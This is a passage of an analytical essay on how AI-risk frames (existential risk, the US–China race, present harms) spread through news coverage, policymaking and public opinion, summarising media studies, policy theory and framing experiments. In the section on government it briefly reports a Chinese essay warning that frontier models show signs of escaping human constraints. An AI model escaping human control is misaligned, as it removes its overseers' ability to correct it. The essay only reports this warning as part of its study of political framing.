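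In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to summarise and sort the harms described in English-language articles from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI, about half covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception. A third covered legal risks and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, or about 3% of all the AI articles they collected. The existential-risk frame was therefore easy to find in the news, but few articles about AI used it.

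In that study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). The model's sorting was only moderately accurate, so a gap this small deserves caution. The researchers kept only the six categories in which the model found at least 70% of the examples that people had marked.

The same team achieved much better accuracy with a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covered 12,385 articles from six countries. Economic, social and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use of AI appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones.

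In the American articles, left-wing and right-wing outlets framed some of the same topics differently. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% from left-wing ones, but the right-wing outlets often meant bias against conservatives, such as chatbots that favoured left-wing views. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The two sides' stories had different victims, culprits and likely remedies, so counting topics does not show how outlets framed them. When covering failures of AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to use weak safeguards to illustrate the problem, while right-wing outlets tended to use human extinction or loss of control.

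Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-wing outlets. The researchers could retrieve the text of fewer than one in five of the articles they identified, partly because many were behind paywalls.

### Do newspapers repeat the industry's hype?

Critics have long accused the press of passing on companies' promises. Vicsek and colleagues cite earlier research in which business voices heavily influenced English-language coverage of AI, but their own study of three elite newspapers found more cautious coverage. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, including whether it stressed benefits or costs and whether it made grand promises. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than hype. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned a fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. "Superintelligence"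 hardly appeared, and writers who used it were usually criticising it.

The same articles also partly support the critics. Coverage was much more favourable when everyone quoted had a stake in the product, either from selling it or from having developed it at a university.

| Whom the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
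| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The sources may not fully explain the frame, because a journalist who has already decided to write a critical column may see no need to call the company. Newspapers also handled these sources differently. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times still stressed costs, often because the reporter raised them, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

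The choice of newspapers changes the overall result. Across all three, 46% of articles stressed benefits and 37% stressed costs. But the Journal published almost half of the articles and was by far the most positive. In the Times and the Post alone, 46% of articles stressed costs and 34% stressed benefits.

The study's year also fell in a lull, when the three newspapers were publishing less about AI than in 2019 and were looking back on disappointments such as IBM's Watson. It ended five months before ChatGPT was released. Comparing the study with the alarm that Ryazanov and colleagues found doesn't show that the press changed its mind, because the two studies have no newspaper in common and their periods overlap by only a month. Ryazanov and colleagues excluded the Times and the Post because both charge for access, and the Journal was not among their 18 sites.

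News coverage looks more commercial in CSET's study than in either of the others, partly because CSET counted press releases as articles. Allaham and colleagues removed sites that distribute them.

Caution and hype can also appear in the same article. Vicsek and colleagues found that grand promises usually took up only a sentence or two and were linked to someone in the industry. On the five-grade scale, such a claim counts only as attributed. A word search will count the promise even if a researcher who reads the whole article may classify the article as sceptical.

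### Headlines and house style

Headlines make it harder to keep a claim attributed. "Some researchers warn that" takes up most of the space, so editors look for a short phrase that readers already know. The Reynolds Journalism Institute quotes a Wall Street Journal headline, "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race", which presents the arms race as a known fact and addresses only Apple's position in it. An article may qualify the phrase used in its headline, but many people will read only the headline.

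House style has a more lasting effect. Most newsrooms have a stylebook that tells writers which terms to use, and reporters follow it without debating them each time. The stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, is especially influential. According to the American Economic Association's *Does slanted language affect public opinion?*, AP's members often print its articles with little or no change.

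In 2013 Define American, an advocacy group, and its partners petitioned the Associated Press (AP) to stop using "illegal immigrant". They argued that an action can be illegal but a person cannot. AP dropped the term that April. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), the economist Milena Djourelova used AP's decision to test whether a change of label spreads to other outlets and whether it affects readers. If the decision caused other outlets to change, those that had relied more on AP's articles should have changed more. Djourelova measured that reliance with the kind of software used to detect plagiarism.

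The outlets did follow AP. In a 2020 version of the study, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, articles using the term fell by 28% in outlets that relied on AP, compared with other outlets. People whose local media had made the change also became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The effect was larger among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants, and it did not extend to other political issues.

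Unlike the names in the naming game, "illegal immigrant" contains a moral judgment, so removing the label also removed part of a frame. "AI arms race" could work similarly, since it implies that there are opponents and that falling behind is dangerous. "Frontier AI" seems less likely to work this way, because most readers have no strong feelings about frontiers in software.

The case is encouraging for advocates with few resources, because the advocates here persuaded one organisation and its decision reached many newsrooms they had never contacted. It resembles the simulations in which a few well-connected agents changed everyone's vocabulary.

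But a stylebook mainly controls what reporters write in their own voice. *The Language of Immigration Reporting*, a study by Define American with the MIT Center for Civic Media, found that four major newspapers used denigrating terms for immigrants increasingly often between 2014 and 2018. Much of that language came from people they quoted. Define American had campaigned for the change, so it had an interest in the subject, but the finding is plausible because reporters can't rewrite a politician's words to fit house style.

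The Wall Street Journal can keep writing "AI" in its own sentences, but its readers will still see Trump's term, "Super Intelligence," whenever the paper quotes him using it.

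## How policymakers adopt a frame

While a newspaper can use a frame one day and drop it the next, an official who adopts one may have to write a bill based on it, find money for the bill and defend it against people who would lose out. Officials therefore need a workable proposal and good timing as well as a convincing description of the problem.

### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on earlier research into organisations that found people often start with a solution and then look for a problem it could solve. He saw the same thing in Washington, and described policymaking there as three streams of activity that run side by side. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, often because of a dramatic event or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream,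 specialists work on possible solutions. The politics stream covers the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who holds office. When all three favour the same action, a policy window opens, and an advocate has a short time to connect a solution to the problem.

The Hugging Face attack may have given two members of Congress an opportunity to advance their bill on shutdown powers, since they could present it as a response to the attack.

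Solutions usually take much longer to prepare than problems take to appear. Kingdon used the term "softening up" for the process in which researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills, often for years. Most ideas fade, and some combine with others. Those that survive tend to be affordable, technically feasible and compatible with the values of the people who must approve them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them, so an advocate who starts drafting after a crisis is probably too late.

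A frame without a remedy, such as the one in the 2023 extinction statement, is weak in policymaking, however alarming the problem. According to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, advocacy that spends money only on defining a problem is less likely to succeed than advocacy that spends it on both the problem and a proposal.

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 US federal documents on AI strategy from 2016 to 2020. Many included broad statements about ethics, but most of the specific proposals concerned research, data, defence and skilled workers. Privacy did better than other ethical concerns, and inequality did worse. Schiff's preliminary explanation is that engineers could offer technical fixes for privacy, while serious remedies for inequality would have conflicted with the aim of faster innovation.

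The British foreign policy institute Chatham House (2026) advises governments to prepare for an AI crisis by deciding in advance what would trigger action, who would take charge and how to explain the crisis to the public. This advice is sensible if Kingdon is right about timing, although a prepared explanation could mislead people if a different kind of crisis occurs.

Kingdon's model shares a weakness with the Overton window. Once a law has passed, almost anyone can describe how the three streams met, but the model gives little help in predicting when they will meet.

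### What officials say to each other and to the public

Softening up happens mostly among specialists. In *Discursive Institutionalism*, Schmidt (2008) calls this kind of talk coordinative discourse, which officials, experts, interest groups and activists use to agree on a policy. She distinguishes this from communicative discourse, in which political leaders present the policy to the public, and opposition parties, journalists, campaigners and voters respond.

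Policymakers can adopt a frame that is rarely used in public debate. Some subjects, such as banking reform, are too technical to hold the public's attention. In other cases, leaders avoid a label that would cause trouble. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, essentially accepted the idea of a European army in talks with other governments, but denied that it was an army once British newspapers raised the alarm. Anyone who followed only his public statements would have underestimated how far the idea had spread.

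Schmidt argues that how a country is governed affects how much its leaders focus on persuading the public or negotiating privately. In Britain and France, where one authority makes most decisions, leaders put more effort into persuading the public. In Germany and Italy, where many authorities share power, they put more into private negotiation and tell the public less, because revealing details could upset the compromise. The European Union is an extreme case, with elaborate negotiation and no elected central government to explain the results. The United States does a lot of both, and they often work against each other. A campaign that persuades British voters may therefore have little effect on EU policymakers.

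Politicians who have publicly accepted an argument may feel obliged to follow its implications even if their preferences have not changed. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment. It gives advocates a reason to value an official's use of their frame even when they doubt the official is sincere.

### Private advice

Coordinative discourse is hard to study because most of it leaves no public record. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the think tank CeSIA, has published an insider's account of it. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

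Segerie describes three approaches to a meeting with an official. The "bazooka" delivers an urgent message whether or not the official wants to hear it. The "useful assistant" asks what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject is not the assistant's main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to that concern, and the assistant becomes a trusted adviser, the third approach. Segerie began with the bazooka and still thinks it can work in a parliament, which has hundreds of members to try. In the French executive, one bad meeting can do lasting damage because perhaps three or four people matter and they all know one another.

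According to the account, CeSIA's memos often assure an official that a phrase or measure is politically safe because another official document already contains it. Each document that includes a frame therefore makes that frame easier for the next official to use. CeSIA also supports its private advice with a poll in which French respondents favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one. When CeSIA worked on the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which companies publish answers to a standard set of questions, it made sure the questions covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which risks become unacceptable.

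One of Segerie's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators, objects that officials will mostly cite language that was already inside the Overton window. On this view, CeSIA may be adapting to the debate when it thinks it is changing it. A reader who works in French policy circles argued that bad private advice goes uncorrected because outsiders never see it, and that advisers who want to keep their access have reason to avoid subjects officials don't want to discuss. The same reader doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes for which it claimed partial credit. Segerie clarified that CeSIA had been absent from most of the decisions he listed as examples of invisible work.

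Access to the executive is also fragile, since an election can remove every official an adviser knows. Public campaigns are slower, but their effects may survive a change of government.

### Two studies of what legislators respond to

Two American studies from before ChatGPT offer more rigorous evidence, although on narrower questions. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank, and emphasised either economic and technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

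The researchers then counted who clicked on a link and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Ethical and economic messages did equally well. In a later article for general readers, Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30% and added that the ethical and economic frames did equally well regardless of the legislators' party.

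Because the researchers assigned the messages at random, this is good evidence that the content affected who clicked. But a click, which may have come from an assistant, doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and a 34% increase may mean few extra offices if few engaged with the control message. Each office also received only one frame, whereas legislators normally hear several competing frames. None of the messages used the existential-risk frame.

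*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether the public leads Congress or follows it. The study covered 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames (innovation, ethics and international competition) and compared how often each group used them from week to week.

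The table shows how much more Congress posted in weeks when public posts rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical variation.

| Subject | Congress's posts in an average week | Extra posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% (not statistically significant) |
| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% (not statistically significant) |

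Posts by Congress were associated with an increase of only about 2% in public posts about AI. Schiff found the same pattern with a second model that included all three groups and allowed for delays of up to two weeks. The public seemed to lead Congress's attention to AI in general and to innovation, but not to ethics or competition.

For ethics, the estimate was still 13%, and with only about two posts a week, the study could easily have missed a real effect. People who used #AI were probably keener on technology than most voters, and a news event could have prompted both the public and Congress to post, so Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

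Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI posts that were about ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, and the share about competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter. Among the public, the share about ethics rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably picked up both frames mainly from other people.

### How the race frame took hold in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon cited competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get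 ahead. Defence contractors cited the same competition to ask for more military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a data company that won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

A federal commission, the National Security Commission on AI, then turned the concern into proposals. Chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, it warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

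People from the same circles helped carry out such policies. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. WIRED traced the key work on export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET, the think tank that counted AI frames in the press, and at the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House technology advisers.

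ChatGPT appeared a month after the controls, so public excitement about chatbots cannot explain them. The sequence fits Kingdon's model well, because specialists had prepared the remedy before most people were paying attention. It also fits Schmidt's idea of coordinative discourse, since a small group of officials and experts did much of the work.

After ChatGPT's release, the officials' concern shifted towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Some came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would win the race and gain lasting dominance.

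Some of the same funding supported research on existential risk. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET, the research organisation RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. A person can consistently hold both frames if they believe that AGI is dangerous and that an authoritarian government would handle it worse. But money intended to reduce catastrophic risk may have helped spread the idea of a race that makes those risks harder to manage. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

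### The same race with a different remedy

President Trump kept the race frame in 2025 but used it to support different policies. On his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that the order had held American companies back without any sign that China would do the same.

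| | Biden administration | Trump administration from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How the United States wins | It reaches AGI before China | The world runs on American technology |
| What could make it lose | China gets enough advanced chips | Regulation slows American companies, or other countries adopt Chinese systems |
| Main remedy | Restrict exports of chips | Remove rules and export American products widely |

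The Trump column simplifies the administration's position, because its officials disagreed about AGI and export controls. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for tighter export controls, warning that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Both sides accepted that there was a race, so in Washington the frame had reached the "shared ground" grade. The administration made the frame official policy in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

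Companies and investors also used the frame against state laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race. OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

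This is strong evidence that companies promoted the frame and stood to gain from it, but weaker evidence that they caused its success, because the Chinese government's plan had already worried American officials. A financial interest also doesn't show that someone is insincere, and Transformer acknowledges that some supporters of the frame have legitimate concerns.

### Is China racing?

The strongest evidence against the frame is China's own AI policy. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state effort to build AGI would probably require. China's economic planning agency has compared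 AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which every country can use without any one country winning.

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing to make AI cheaper, more widely used and better integrated with machines.

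People who believe the rivalry is real reply that China's 2017 plan did state a goal of world leadership, and that a rival does not need to seek AGI to gain a military or economic advantage from AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to AGI, so its current priorities may not last. Published plans may also leave out military work. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says China emphasizes using AI widely partly because it is short of advanced chips. Supporters of export controls can take this as a sign that the controls are working.

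These replies are better evidence that the two countries compete than that they are running the same race. The dispute depends mainly on whether the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent advantage. If it would, even a small chance that China is trying to build AGI is a serious worry. If AI spreads more like electricity did, being first matters much less, and saving a few months doesn't justify cutting safety rules.

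The frame could also help create the race it describes. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant said its opening line made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### The existential-risk frame in government

The existential-risk frame reached the top of government later than the race frame and lost influence there sooner. Britain is the clearest case. In March 2023 its government set out a "pro-innovation" approach that relied on existing regulators. By early June, industry leaders had signed the extinction statement and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was about to discuss international AI rules with President Biden, according to WiredGov's *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity*. The Bletchley summit followed in November, and Britain created a public AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

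*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the change to a perceived crisis and to a frame that presented AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. The timing supports this, but it does not show how much of the change came from the frame rather than from ChatGPT, company lobbying or Sunak's wish for Britain to lead. *Governance fix* (Ulnicane) places the summit among the first international initiatives on generative AI, along with the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the OECD, so British officials were not acting alone.

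Critics at the time asked whether the alarm was sincere. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) cites the argument by Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, that developers who think their technology is so dangerous could simply pause. Cheung also warns that governments can use "the public interest" to justify a policy without saying who the public is, and that duller problems, such as AI's effects on journalism, may then get less attention.

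The retreat came with changes of government. Labour won Britain's 2024 election, and its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government needed "a sense of humility" in dealing with large technology companies. Shearer and Davies (2025) describe this as part of a wider shift towards treating AI as a technology on which national power depends. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to talk about opportunity. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the United States later renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes were created under the safety frame and kept working on AI models under the new one.

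The frame returned in 2026 with new incidents, the shutdown bill and the proposed ban on superintelligence. In November Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

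In the American debate, the essay undermines the claim that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI, and it gives supporters of an international agreement an official Chinese text to cite. But it does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and a government that fears losing control of AI may still want to build it before its rivals do.

### How one state's law changes another state's debate

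Officials also learn how to talk about a policy by watching places that have already adopted it. *Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi, Shipan and Wüest, 2021) examines this process through the spread of smoking bans across American states. The researchers used software to sort by topic more than 52,000 paragraphs from newspapers in 49 states, published between 1996 and 2013. For each state, they identified the other states whose laws it tended to follow, then checked whether smoking bans in those states predicted how its own newspapers discussed the subject.

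Bans elsewhere predicted how much newspapers wrote about practical matters, such as the effects on bars, restaurants and casinos, but not how often they discussed personal freedom or public health. Gilardi and colleagues explain that a state can learn from its neighbours whether restaurants lose customers, but not whether freedom matters more than health. They had expected the moral arguments to fade as bans became normal, but found no such link.

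In this study, one state's law helped to predict the frames in another state, whether or not that second state went on to pass a law. This differs from the usual theory of change, which puts the frame before the law. An advocate might therefore do more for the national debate by helping to pass one state law than by running a national campaign. If AI follows the same pattern, California's act on frontier AI should affect how other states discuss compliance costs and incident reports more than it affects whether people there think extinction is a serious risk. The study measured newspapers, though, and legislators may learn from other states in ways that newspapers do not show.

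### How AI became partisan

A frame can also help one party adopt an issue and drive the other away. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, when AI was still new to most of them. In both parties, most legislators called the social and ethical risks of AI a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans). The parties disagreed on more specific questions. The survey found that 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, while 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans supported formal government regulation.

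The researchers also followed how several early state laws passed.

| Measure | Main problem in the debate | What it required | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019, on risk scores for people awaiting trial | Secret software | Public access to information about the tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019, on AI analysis of job interview videos | Privacy and transparency | Notice to applicants and their consent | Both parties |
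| Illinois, 2021, an amendment on hiring | Racial bias | Reports on the race of applicants and hires | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021, on insurance pricing | Discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022, on facial recognition | Several social and ethical risks | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans joined Democrats |

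Bills about secrecy or privacy drew support from both parties, while bills about racial bias revived an older partisan dispute. Colorado's facial recognition law was an exception because it was strict but still won some Republican votes. Six academics testified for it, the businesses and agencies that might use the technology did not unite against it, and the debate covered schools as well as policing. Jacobson and colleagues call it "subsystem shopping" when advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area gives it the best chance.

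Businesses can also help policymakers adopt a frame. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, was central to drafting the Idaho law. Its members lose customers when courts use risk scores to release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to support restrictions on the software.

Only about 2% of those surveyed responded. The researchers also studied only measures that passed, so they could not see bills that failed because of partisanship. Their evidence ends in 2022, and they report that since then public opinion on AI has divided further along party lines and AI developers have become better at coordinated lobbying.

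Avoiding a partisan frame can also mean giving up part of the remedy. Idaho's bill originally required proof that the risk-scoring tools were free of bias. Its sponsor won over the opponents after shifting the argument to transparency, and legislators removed the requirement to prove the tools unbiased before the unanimous vote.

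## Rival frames, public reactions and loss of control over a message

When a group promotes a frame, companies, parties and other campaigners usually respond with frames of their own. Listeners may accept either frame, parts of both, or neither. Most experiments on political messages leave out these rival frames, which makes the frame being tested look more powerful than it is.

### When people hear both sides

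For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how people respond to rival frames. They asked adults and students about two disputes, one over limits on a city's growth and the other over an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some people read a single frame, some read frames from both sides, and a control group read none. On the city's growth, one frame stressed the open land that limits would save, and another stressed the higher housing costs they would cause. Chong and Druckman had already sorted the frames into strong and weak ones by asking other people how persuasive each one was.

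A strong frame on its own changed people's opinions. When people read strong frames from both sides, the effects mostly cancelled out. Repeating a weak frame did little to make it more persuasive, and presenting it alongside a strong opposing frame could push people towards the other side. Campaigns that judge themselves by how often a phrase appears may therefore overestimate their influence. "Strong" here means only that people in an earlier test found the frame persuasive, so advocates have to test a frame to know whether it is strong.

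In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman tested how the time between opposing messages changes their effect. When people read the messages together, the effects again cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who had weighed the first message carefully when they read it tended to keep the opinion they had formed.

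Suppose a message raises support for a law by 12 percentage points, the effect halves every week, and opponents have an equally strong message. A typical message test surveys people only right after they hear the first message, so it would show a gain of 12 points. A survey two weeks later would show a gain of 3. If people then hear the opponents' message, support will fall to 9 points below where it started. If they hear both messages on the same day, support won't change.

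Such tests also overstate a message's effect because participants have to read it, while most people scroll past a campaign advertisement, and because participants only have to say what they would do. But the tests can understate the effect too, because a real campaign can repeat its message for years, renewing the effect as it fades.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

The best-known clash between AI frames is between existential risk and present harms. In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* counts Nature's editors among critics who want to push existential risk aside, or into the distant future. Their complaint works as a counter-frame in which talk of extinction is part of the problem, because attention is limited, and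 suits technology companies.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments with 10,800 people to test the complaint that warnings about catastrophe distract from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some groups read five headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

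The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, some results will look significant by chance, so the last column shows which ones stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
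| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
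| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

Extinction stories made existential harm seem more plausible and did not reliably reduce concern about anything else. The only sign of such a reduction, a lower rating for impact in May, did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

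But each group read only one kind of story, so the experiments don't show what happens when the two frames meet in one argument. Participants could also rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas a newspaper's front page and a committee's calendar have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

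The early evidence, from 2023, suggests that institutions gave more attention to both current harms and catastrophic dangers, rather than shifting it from one to the other. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its largest earlier grant to the group. On 1 November ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on current harms. But three of the four sessions on risk at the Bletchley summit dealt with catastrophic dangers, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling those subjects. Grants take months to arrange, so funding for work on current harms could still have fallen later.

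### Which messages people say they would act on

Even if the two frames can coexist in people's minds, one may be much better at getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for rules on AI.

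In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages written for the study, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time, and so saw each message about three times on average. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them give everything high marks.

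Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and their wording mattered least. Those about weapons scored in the middle. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They say they inferred these explanations from research in other fields and have not tested them on AI.

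Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the 2023 statement but stayed very low, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit over a chatbot's part in it.

This evidence is useful for comparing the themes, but it doesn't reliably show how many people any of them would persuade. One theme had to come last, even if all six worked, and a person who picks a message as the most compelling of four may still not sign anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single one could shift its score. The mental health score would have been about zero, the midpoint, without a low-scoring line about an AI therapist. The test also included no opposing messages, whereas in a real campaign companies would answer a message about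 lost jobs with one about new jobs. The search data need care too. Google reports searches relative to the highest point on the graph, so "near zero" means few compared with the peak, and people who had just read about the statement in a newspaper had little need to look it up.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger set of tests with a different aim: to help people understand AI and its biases and to build support for policies against harm. In three survey experiments, 7,867 American adults either read one short message, shown for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions. In separate interviews, the researchers tried out metaphors, such as an amplifier that turns up society's biases and a rigged game that always produces the same winners.

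Before the main surveys, FrameWorks ran a pilot in which 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI as a way of processing large amounts of data. Reading a definition improved their understanding, as measured by nine questions, and 21% said their view of AI had changed. The two best definitions also made people less inclined to describe AI as sentient, which the researchers counted as progress.

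That choice of measure favours one side of the debate, perhaps unintentionally. Defining AI as pattern-finding leads more easily to the question of whose data the patterns come from, a present-harms question, than to loss of control, although a system need not be conscious to escape its developers' control. The surveys also ended in March 2023, before the extinction statement and three years before publication, so respondents had heard much less of the argument than the people a campaign would address in 2026.

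### Getting people to act is a different job

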